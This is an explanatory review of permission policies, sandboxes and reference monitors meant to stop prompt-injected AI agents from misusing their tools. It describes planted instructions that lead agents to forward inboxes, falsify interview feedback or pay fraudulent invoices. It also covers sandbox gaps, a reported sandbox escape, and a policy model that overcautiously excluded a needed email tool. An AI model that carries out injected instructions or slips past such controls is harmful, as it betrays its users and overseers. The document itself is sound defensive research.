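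Often the correct argument for a tool call is known only after the agent has read some data. For example, a user who wants to refund last week's payment gives neither a name nor an amount, because both are in the transaction history. A policy written from the request alone would have to allow any amount to go to any account. The policy can instead specify where the values must come from. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can use information to make a decision without treating it as permission. The agent may take a recipient's address from a trusted directory, for example, but a sentence in a retrieved document cannot authorize it to send a report to more people.

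Sometimes the task is in a document that the agent has to fetch. Tiffany and colleagues give the example "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". Only the first step, fetching the page, is predictable. The tasks might include sending an email, making a payment or booking a restaurant, so a list of permitted tools written beforehand would have to include every tool the assistant has.

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that are each acceptable. The shop may refund a cracked kettle or replace it, but an agent that does both gives the customer €45 and a new kettle. Similarly, the agent in Ravindran and Deochake's example copies database records to GitHub through calls that are each acceptable. Zhou and Zhang point out that failures complicate this further. If the payment system does not confirm a refund, the agent cannot tell whether the money was sent, and trying again may pay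 the customer twice.

Finally, whether a call is acceptable can depend on what some text means. If a user asks the assistant to summarise `notes.md` and email the summary to Alice, a policy can fix the file and the address, but it also matters whether the summary is accurate. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' test attacks, the agent compiles interview feedback using the right tool and the right file, but changes a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire".

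### Tools that run programs

An open-ended tool, such as a shell or a Python interpreter, accepts a program, command or query as its argument. The shop would have one if it replaced `search_orders` with a tool that runs any database query the agent writes.

The effects of a shell command depend on the program it starts, the files that program reads and any other programs it starts in turn, so matching the command's text does not limit them. Suppose a policy lets a coding agent run only one exact command, which runs the project's tests. The tests are programs that the agent edits as part of its job, so the agent can change what the allowed command does by editing a test.

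Actions are even harder to list in advance when an agent can use a general interpreter, which runs any program it receives. Permission to use the interpreter is in effect permission to do anything a program can do from the user's account. A monitor could check each program before it runs, but no general method can determine everything an arbitrary program will do. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore describe rules that deny particular command strings as guardrails against accidents. Such rules can stop a well-behaved agent from deleting a folder by mistake.

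One solution is to replace the open-ended tool with narrow ones. Tiffany and colleagues compare `send_money(recipient, amount)`, whose arguments show what the call will do, with `run_python(source)`, whose source code would have to be analyzed to find that out. For web access in Claude Code, Anthropic similarly suggests denying general download commands and using the built-in WebFetch tool, which accepts rules about domains. Since other shell commands can still reach the network, Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox if the restriction must hold.

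Narrow tools work well for the shop, which needs only four, but less well for a coding agent. Most of a coding agent's work is running new code, and someone has to build and maintain a separate tool for everything else it might need.

### Limiting files and network instead of commands

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment offers. A sandbox restricts that environment, so nobody has to predict which commands the agent will run.

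In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. According to Anthropic, the operating system then lets shell commands and any programs they start write only to the working folder and a temporary folder. The commands can contact only approved internet domains, and none are approved at first. These limits apply however the agent words a command. By default, the commands can still read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as off limits.

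Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with tighter network settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, commands have no network access and can write only in the current workspace. Some workspace folders, including the one with the project's version history, stay read-only. If a user turns on network access, commands can contact any outside address unless the user also enables a separate feature that enforces a list of domains. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in the sandbox, and it allows connections to expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

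Other coding agents have no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists OpenCode as relying only on permission rules and analysis of each command's text.

A sandbox can save work, because commands inside it can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives fewer prompts as one reason for introducing the feature. But somebody has to configure it, and the work depends on the machine and the project:

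- On Linux, users have to install two supporting packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.
- Programs such as `npm` and `terraform` may need permission to write in other folders, and each new internet domain needs approval.
- Most database drivers cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved address. On macOS, neither can Git when it uses the SSH protocol.
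- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so users who need it have to exempt its commands.

A command exempted from the sandbox runs with the user's full access, and a broad exemption covers everything the program can do. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing access to a specific folder or domain instead, where that is enough. Two default settings also reduce protection for the sake of convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose running it again outside. The user normally has to approve the second attempt, but an existing allow rule for the command approves it automatically. An organisation can turn both defaults off.

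Stronger isolation also has drawbacks. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox for Linux, notes that people must manage system images for containers and microVMs (small virtual machines). These sandboxes also take time to start, which is noticeable when an agent runs many short commands.

These drawbacks may be one reason why many people don't run their agents in a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Fewer than 40% of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox. Their complaints included sharing files with the sandbox and having to set up their tools and logins again. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at his university, and he treats the results as anecdotal.

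Sandboxes can also fail. Prasakis cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and then broke into Hugging Face. Even a sandbox that works perfectly restricts access without regard to the task's purpose. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak, because the domain hosts both the project's own code and strangers' repositories.

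### How Sapien uses earlier results

Sapien, from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is a reference monitor for stateful policies. A language model writes a policy for each request from the user's words and the tools' documentation, and Sapien checks every tool call against that policy. How much to trust a model to write policies is a separate question from what the policy language can express.

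A simple list allows the same calls throughout a task. In Sapien, the permitted calls depend on the history h of calls and results so far. If L(P) is the set of complete sequences that policy P accepts, the agent can make the calls in

A(P, h) = { c : h followed by c is the start of some sequence in L(P) }.

Sapien describes these sequences with regular expressions, a notation programmers normally use for patterns in text. In `a . b`, call `a` must come before call `b`. `a + b` allows either one, `a*` allows any number of calls to `a`, and `a || b` requires both but lets their steps mix. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` blocks the email until the agent has read the inbox.

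A policy can also save the result of a call under a name and use it to check later arguments. Tiffany and colleagues' example is the request "Pay my Acme invoice". With illustrative tool names, the policy might be:

```
list_invoices@invoices . pay(vendor="Acme",
                             amount=PREDICATE(is_billed))

is_billed(amount): some Acme invoice in invoices
                   is for exactly this amount
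```

`@invoices` saves the list that the first call returns. The vendor is fixed because the user named it. The amount is missing from the request, so the policy instead contains a test that Sapien runs when the agent proposes a payment. If the list shows €320 owed to Acme and €95 owed to another supplier called Bolt, the policy gives these results:

| Calls the agent proposes, in order | Result | Reason |
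|---|---|---|
| pay Acme €320 | blocked | The agent has not read the invoices. |
| list the invoices | allowed | The policy starts with this call. |
| pay Bolt €95 | blocked | The vendor must be Acme. |
| pay Acme €3,200 | blocked | No Acme invoice is for this amount. |
| pay Acme €320 | allowed | The vendor and amount match an invoice. |
| pay Acme €320 again | blocked | The policy has room for only one payment. |

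A list of tool names would allow all six calls. A rule that fixed the vendor but didn't track earlier calls would block only the payment to Bolt. Sapien's policy still depends on the invoice list being genuine. If an attacker added a false Acme invoice for €3,200, the agent could pay it.

Progent lets a model revise the rules during a task in response to new information. In Sapien, the check on the amount stays the same and only its data changes, so text in an invoice cannot rewrite the policy.

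When a request contains several jobs, it may be unclear at first which job a call belongs to. Suppose an agent must forward Acme's invoice to accounting and answer a question from Bob. Each job begins with an inbox search. After the agent searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme", Sapien keeps two interpretations, one for each way of matching the searches to the jobs. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien checks it under both and discards any interpretation in which the search matched to the forwarding job did not return Acme's invoice. The agent can therefore do the steps in either order, and Sapien still checks each job.

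Sapien uses a deferred sub-policy for the TODO list. The initial policy permits one call, which fetches `todo.io/bob`, and leaves a hole after it. Once the page arrives, the policy-writing model uses the page's contents to write a sub-policy for the hole. If the page asks the assistant to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, the sub-policy allows one forwarded message and one email, each with a fixed recipient.

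Whoever can edit the page can therefore change the agent's permissions. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user asked the agent to follow the page, as if its contents had been in the request. Their argument is reasonable for a list that only Bob can edit, but less convincing for a shared document, since Bob may not think of everyone who can edit it as someone who can instruct his assistant.

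Where the meaning of text matters, a policy can use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question. For Alice's email, the model receives only the notes and the proposed message, and checks whether the message faithfully summarises the notes. This gives an attacker fewer places to plant instructions than if the model received the rest of the agent's work. The answer can only block a call that the other rules would have allowed. A misled model might approve a false summary, but the agent still couldn't send it to anyone except Alice.

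### Testing Sapien against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with lists of tool names. In both cases, a model wrote a new policy for each task, so the experiment did not test templates. The tasks came from AgentDojo and Toolathlon. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated workplaces, travel services and banks, each with 11 to 28 tools. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that involve 32 applications and more than 600 tools.

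Most security tests plant hidden instructions and count how often the agent follows them, so a good result may come from the model's resistance to the attack. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker could already make the agent propose any call, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a model would approve the call, and that a sub-policy written from text the attacker could influence would permit everything.

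For each case, software checked whether the policy prohibited a tool the attack needed. If the policy didn't, the software replayed a known successful attack where one existed, and a language model searched for others. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

| Tasks | Attack cases | Blocked by tool-name lists | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 for each model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
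| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, four models | 40 for each model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Tool-name lists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The Toolathlon attacks, which the researchers wrote themselves, target tools and data that the task does use, so a list of names offers little protection against them. An agent's risk in practice depends on how often attackers can reach their goals with the tools it already needs.

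The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement comes from memory. Sapien can limit a call to the recipient or folder named in the request, and so can Progent's rules. This requires no record of earlier calls. Tiffany and colleagues did not test a policy that checks arguments but ignores history. Sapien's model also reviewed and corrected its draft, while the model that wrote the lists got only one attempt.

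Attacks that depended on the meaning of text or on instructions from an untrusted document made up 82.1% of those Sapien missed on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. This is partly because the test treats every check by a model as useless. One AgentDojo attack, which accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, only asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer. No monitor of tool calls could block it, because it involves no tool call.

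A further 16% of the failures on Toolathlon came from policies that were looser than necessary, such as one that named a folder when the task involved a single file. On AgentDojo, 16.1% of failures came from not restricting what the agent could read. Tighter rules would have stopped these attacks but might also have blocked pages the agent had good reason to visit.

Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with a policy than without one. On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model, while those using tool-name lists completed up to two fewer. On the Toolathlon sample, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 with no policy. Some tasks failed because the policy was too literal. In one, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the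 hotel as "London Luxury".

Tool-name lists did worse than Sapien on the full set of Toolathlon tasks, although they are less precise. A model writing such a list must either allow a tool for every purpose or leave it out, and it often left out sensitive tools. In an AgentDojo task with an emailed TODO list, the model left out `send_email` as too dangerous, and the task failed because one item required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the TODO list, then allowed it to reply only to the person who sent it.

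Sapien was also slower. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with tool-name lists and 548 with no policy. Writing the policy took 148 of the 679 seconds.

These results do not show that Sapien can control open-ended tools. Tiffany and colleagues denied general Python execution to every agent, including those with no policy, and required Sapien's policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could run. A few tasks would otherwise have used Python. Because the ban applied to every agent, comparing agents with and without a policy does not measure any work the ban prevented.

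### What a template can absorb

Some of Sapien's policies would make good templates. The invoice policy has one value that changes with the request, the vendor, and an organisation might add a limit:

```
template pay_invoice(vendor, max_amount)

list the invoices, then make at most one payment
  to {vendor}
  for the exact amount of one of {vendor}'s invoices
  and no more than {max_amount}
```

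The user or a trusted system fills in the vendor, head office sets the limit, and the monitor reads the amount from the invoices during the task. The template can therefore handle an argument whose value nobody knows in advance, provided the template's author knows where the value will come from. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing "parameterized policy templates" for similar tasks to save time, but have not tested this.

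*ROPE* (2026) describes another way to reuse part of a policy. Once for each set of tools, someone marks the arguments that could do harm if an attacker chose them, such as a payment's recipient or an item's new owner. For each task, a model then decides which sources may supply those arguments, and ordinary software checks the source at every call that changes something. The marks can stay the same from task to task, and nobody has to predict the order of the calls.

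A template can also prevent harmful sequences, but only those its author has foreseen. For example, the shop could add a rule that an order may have a refund or a replacement, but not both. Blocking whole classes of combinations would catch more of the unforeseen ones, but the catalogue of 16 policies for 32 tools shows how much ordinary work this can stop.

In customer service, many wrong calls break conditions that someone could write in advance. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a monitor with formally verified rules, reports 572 blocked calls in which the agent lacked authorisation. In 338, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it tried to act on something the customer did not own. Some calls had both faults. The shop's ownership condition would cover the second kind, and a stateful template could require confirmation before each change. These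 figures include only calls that the monitor's rules caught, so they don't measure how many wrong calls no rule would describe.

When the same call is right for one task and wrong for another, templates help if there are only a few kinds of task and a trusted system can tell them apart. The shop's ticket form could ask customers whether they want a refund or a delivery update, and the ticket system could then choose a template with or without `issue_refund`. A general assistant has no such form, so a person or system has to interpret each request before choosing a template. A misinterpretation can grant the wrong permissions even if every template is sound.

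For open-ended tools, a template can set the sandbox's limits, with blanks for the project folder and permitted domains. Anthropic publishes starter configurations for common situations. An organisation that distributes one must also prevent people from accidentally loosening it. The University of Vermont warns its staff and students that Claude Code merges sandbox rules from different settings files, so users can widen what commands may read. Administrators can prevent this with another setting. However, such a template cannot restrict a general interpreter to the user's intended purpose.

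When an agent's task is written in a document, a template can set few of the permissions in advance. It can specify which document the agent may follow and exclude some tools regardless of the document's contents. The template's author cannot list the permissions for a task they haven't seen, so a model or a person has to work those out when the document arrives.

The meaning of text can't be a parameter either, though an organisation can sometimes avoid judging it. The shop could replace `send_email` with a tool that sends a standard refund notice and takes only an order number and an amount, which the monitor could check against the shop's records. But if a customer asks why the kettle cracked, the agent has to write its own answer, and the template can control who receives it but not whether it is true.

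## Can a model write the policy for each task?

Whoever writes a standing policy has to do so before knowing what users will ask for. A language model can write a task-specific policy after the request arrives, so the policy can name the recipient, folder or order that the request mentions. The model should write the policy before the agent opens any emails or web pages, because text in them could influence the permissions.

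A model that writes the policy for each task is doing a security engineer's job, usually without anyone checking the result. In tests, policies written this way stop most prompt injection attacks. There is less evidence on how often they block legitimate work, and some recent results are poor.

### A policy for every request

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation a general assistant will meet. Their system, Conseca, uses a separate language model to write a policy for each request and ordinary code to check the agent's actions against it.

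The policy-writing model receives the request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, meaning facts the developer believes attackers cannot alter. In the prototype, an assistant for a Linux computer, these include the date, the users' email addresses and the names of files, but not the contents of files or emails. More context allows a more precise policy. If the context lists the members of the user's team, for example, the policy can limit emails to those people instead of the whole company. But every extra source also gives attackers another place to hide instructions, and even an email address can be long enough to contain some.

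In one example, Alice asks the assistant to answer her urgent work emails. The model writes a policy that forbids deletion and allows `send_email` only if the sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `@work.com`, and the subject contains `urgent`. It also gives a plain-language reason for each rule so that a user or auditor can check it.

This short policy is both too permissive and too strict. The recipient condition looks for matching text anywhere in the address, so it would accept `bob@work.com.example.net`, which could belong to an outsider. The subject condition would block a reply headed "Server down". According to the stated reason, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, so someone who read only the reason would approve a looser rule than the one described. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

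The evaluation ran the prototype on 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and averaged the results over five trials. It also included a planted email with a request to send all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Standing: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
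| Standing: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The experiment is one of the few direct comparisons between generated and standing policies, but both standing policies were crude. A hand-written policy that let the agent change files but limited whom it could email might have done as well as Conseca. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they tested only one kind of attack.

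Conseca's policy also stays fixed during the task, so it cannot adapt when the instructions are in an email the agent has not yet read. Because Conseca checks each action separately, a hijacked agent could try to do harm through a series of permitted actions, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out.

### Revising the policy during the task

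Progent also begins with a policy that a model writes from the request and the tool descriptions, but it can change the policy as the agent learns more. After each tool call, it goes through these steps:

1. A model decides whether the call might make a policy change necessary. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so planted text in the result cannot affect this decision.
2. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
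3. If Progent's solver finds that the new policy only narrows the old one, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Later changes depend on what the agent reads:

| What the agent reads | Proposed change | Result |
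|---|---|---|
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages | Needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow messages only to that name | Takes effect automatically |
| A planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow `send_email` | Needs approval |

The solver cannot distinguish the first change from the third, because in both cases the agent requests more tools after reading an email. It guarantees only that a person or a rule must approve the expansion.

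Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and also plants instructions in what the agents read. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. The researchers also varied how Progent handled changes on AgentDojo:

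| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On this benchmark, the user's request alone is usually enough to rule out what the attacker wants.

The headline figures come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The results therefore don't depend on the user's good judgement, but they also don't show what the approval requirement adds. Refusing every expansion led to slightly fewer successful attacks. The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. It doesn't show whether real users review permissions that carefully.

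On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval. The share of tasks that need approval could be higher, because one task can involve several updates. Progent also counts updates that change nothing as narrowings, which lowers the percentage of expansions. If each task involved ten updates and each update had an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, 46% of tasks would need at least one approval. The real share is probably lower, because a task that needs one expansion is more likely to need others.

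The main tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. Newer agents are harder to hijack, so Progent has fewer successful attacks to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, for example, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. Which model writes the policies seems to matter less, since attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model tested.

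Shi and colleagues also used hand-written rules. On AgentDojo, they wrote general rules that allowed harmless read-only tools on every task, so the model didn't have to include them in each policy. On ASB, the model wrote all the rules, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. When the researchers wrote the ASB rules themselves, attack success fell to 0%. This result favours hand-written rules, but the people who wrote them had extra knowledge. Shi and colleagues think that even a person could not identify the malicious tools without being told which ones to trust.

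These tests count successful attacks, so they miss policies that are wrong for other reasons. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear the old orders from a test account, meaning to archive them. If the model writing the policy thinks this means deleting them, it will write a policy that allows deletion. An agent that runs on the same model may well misread the request the same way, and the policy will not stop it from deleting the orders.

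### Using the permissions that services already offer

A model has less room for error if it only selects from permissions that somebody else has defined. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. These services support OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in a user's account without the user's password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a list of operations, such as reading calendar events.

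MiniScope arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, with one scope below another if its operations are a subset of the other's. When the agent submits a plan, a solver selects scopes so as to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v,

subject to the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. Here x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is based on how many operations the scope allows. MiniScope then asks the user to grant any new scopes once, for the session or permanently.

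The agent's plan can contain mistakes or planted instructions, but the solver turns it into permissions by a fixed rule. Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to measure how well language models choose permissions by themselves. On artificial requests for ten real applications, commercial models chose the smallest sufficient set of permissions in only 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. The models are now old, but this test measures permission errors more directly than an attack success rate does.

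The smallest set of permissions is not always well defined. In Google Calendar, users can authorise 24 of the 37 operations through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Suppose one scope lets the agent read a calendar and its settings, and another lets it read a calendar and its sharing list. An agent that only needs to read the calendar could use either, and neither is narrower. MiniScope chooses by cost, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Counting operations also does not show which scope exposes more sensitive data.

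MiniScope controls which operations the agent can use but not their arguments, so once a user has granted permission to send email, a hijacked agent can write to anyone. Its solver also finds the least privilege needed for the agent's plan, and that plan may differ from what the user wanted. If a planted instruction adds deletion to the plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

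### Reusable rules with permissions for each task

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, take a middle course, in which a model drafts general rules before deployment and the system adds permissions for each task. Preparing the rules takes three steps:

1. A model reads the tool descriptions, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks, and drafts rules that should apply to many tasks.
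2. A solver looks for situations in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules.
3. Administrators review the rules, which then stay fixed.

ActGov infers from the user's request which tools and resources the task needs. It allows a call only if it stays within those tools and resources and breaks none of the general rules. One such rule blocks any deletion that the task doesn't require.

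The rules refer to records rather than to particular tasks or addresses. A record is a fact about a tool call and has a small number of possible values. The record for an argument's source has six. For example, an email address may have come from the user or from untrusted text, or the agent's model may have made it up. Ordinary software computes most records from the call and the history, but a language model fills in some, including the source of an argument.

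Because each record has few possible values, the solver can consider every combination. It searches for a set of records r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v).

The solver searches for a possible situation in which the policy's decision breaks a safety requirement. If it finds none, the rules meet all the stated requirements. This proof does not cover unstated requirements, and it assumes that the records are correct. If the model records a planted account number as one that the user supplied, a verified rule may allow a payment to that account.

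Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov and Progent on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's 60 tasks tend to be longer than AgentDojo's, and the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring planted ones. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success |
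|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov prevented about 22 successful attacks in 280 attempts, but the agent completed ten fewer of the 60 tasks. An organisation that rarely faces attacks might not accept that trade-off. The drop in completed tasks was smaller with the other three agent models, and one of them had no drop.

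Progent did far worse on AgentDyn, where agents using it completed between 3.3% and 21.7% of the tasks, depending on which of the four models they ran on. Undefended agents completed between 46.7% and 76.7%. This suggests that policies written from the request alone are often too narrow when the agent has to find out what to do as it works. Shi and colleagues would not have seen this problem on their own benchmarks, which have shorter tasks.

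However, the comparison is not entirely fair to Progent. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their runs approved Progent's expansions, and refusing them would block many of these tasks. They also tuned ActGov's rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases but did no such tuning for Progent. The completion rates on AgentDyn are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the final test probably included all 60 user tasks, some of which had also been used to tune ActGov's rules.

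ActGov's rules did not transfer well between benchmarks. The completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to 10.0% with the AgentDojo rules, and the rate on AgentDojo fell from 75.5% to 22.4% with the AgentDyn rules. No attacks succeeded in either case, because the rules blocked most actions they didn't cover. Only eight of the 19 rules in the published catalogue were used on both benchmarks. Some of the others are very specific, such as a rule against checking a bank balance after a payment unless the user's task requires it. An organisation that adopts another's rules could have the same trouble.

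Zhang and colleagues tested how much the rules depended on the model that drafted them. For this test, they removed the human review, cut the revision rounds from ten to five, and used half of the training cases. With rules drafted by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks. With rules from two other models, it completed less than a third. Halving the training cases again lowered completion with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rules only to 50.0%. These runs do not isolate the effect of the human review, because the full version also used a different drafting model, GPT-5.5.

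Attack success was 0.7% or lower in all of these runs, but some rules blocked nearly twice as much of the agent's work as others. Judging the rules by attack success alone would have missed this difference.

### Templates filled in by a model

A model could also choose a template that experts have written and fill in the blanks from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the model would choose the `pay_invoice` template and enter Acme as the vendor. Head office would already have set the maximum amount.

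The templates would limit the model's mistakes as they limit a team's. If a template caps payments at €500, a model that confuses Acme with another supplier could let the agent pay the wrong invoice, but it could not let the agent pay €3,000 or send the invoice to a stranger, provided that no other template allows this. If the model writes the policy freely, its mistakes have no such limit unless the organisation also imposes a standing policy.

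The closest test is *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), in which a model turns the user's request into narrow permissions. Each permission names a tool, how many times it may be used and the required source of each sensitive argument. For example, a permission might allow one payment whose recipient and amount both appear in the request. Trusted software replaces the model's description of what the tool does with a human-reviewed one, so the model cannot classify a payment as harmless.

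ToolFence then removes the values and stores the rest as a template, such as "send money, with the recipient and amount taken from the user's request". In later sessions, it fills in the template with new values. Storing these templates halved the number of times a model had to judge a call, and attack success stayed near zero. With Qwen3-max as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to 0%, while task completion without an attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

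These stored forms are much like templates, except that a model creates them instead of an expert. The researchers did not compare them with human-written templates or count how often the model filled in a wrong value.

Other systems use parts of the same idea. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies a policy's code in advance and, at run time, has a model supply the facts the code needs. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), software validates a prediction of what a coding task will need and uses it to limit the agent's maximum permissions before the agent sees any text from the project. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common situations and expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written ones.

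No one appears to have tested templates that experts write and a model selects and fills in. The results from MiniScope give some reason for caution, because even the commercial models often failed to find the smallest set of permissions when choosing from a fixed list.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Standing template | Policy written by a model | Template filled in by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
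| Predictability | The same rules apply to every task | Identical requests may produce different policies | The rules are fixed, but the choice of template and values may vary |
| Review effort | Once for the template and once for each team's values | Every task, unless nobody reviews the policies | Once for each template, with checks on some of the model's choices |
| Fit to the task | Allows what any of the expected tasks might need | Can name the people and files in the request | Good if a suitable template exists |
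| Typical failure | Access that a task doesn't need, often for a long time | A rule that is too broad or too narrow for the task | The wrong template or value, within the templates' limits |

Reviewing a policy for every task is impractical at scale. If the shop handles 500 tickets a day and each check takes one minute, someone has to spend more than eight hours a day checking policies. Most organisations would probably skip the review or check only a sample.

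A mistake in a generated policy disappears when the task ends, whereas a standing template can grant excess permissions for years. But a model may repeat the same mistake for every similar request. If it always writes a recipient condition that accepts lookalike addresses, every email task has that flaw, and there is no shared template to correct. The organisation would have to change the model's instructions, which might not fix the flaw.

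A generated policy would add little for the shop's support agent, because the ticket system already supplies the customer and the order, and the rules are the same for every refund. It would help a general assistant much more, but Progent completed few tasks of the kind such an assistant handles in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Better tests would help settle which approach suits which agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongly blocked calls and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A test of model-filled templates would also have to count the requests that no template fits. The system can refuse these requests, ask a person or let the model write a policy freely, but the last option removes the limit that the templates provide.

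## Who decides the cases a policy leaves open?

A policy that can only allow or deny calls must treat them all the same way when its rules can't distinguish between them. Suppose a customer wants €80 back on a mixer because it is too noisy. The mixer may be faulty, or she may have changed her mind, and nothing in the call or the shop's records shows which. If the policy allows such refunds, the shop pays some that it doesn't owe. If it denies them, some customers with faulty mixers get nothing. The refund template can therefore also hold the call until a member of staff decides.

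Asking gives the decision to someone who can look at the particular case, but the protection depends on how that person decides. Suppose a rule covers u calls that the task doesn't need, and the reviewer approves a share a of them. The number that run is then

- u if the rule is "allow"
- a × u if the rule is "ask"
- 0 if the rule is "deny".

If a is close to 1, "ask" protects little better than "allow" and also takes up the reviewer's time. Two 2026 studies make it possible to estimate a, and both estimates are high.

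### When users write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of supervising an assistant with 113 people in the United States who had no software background. Each participant followed a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands, and the assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

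One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review. A language model had judged the actions beforehand, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

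| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking users to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions. Users who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but spent time writing the rules, and their overall saving of about 13 seconds could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since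 people write the rules only once.

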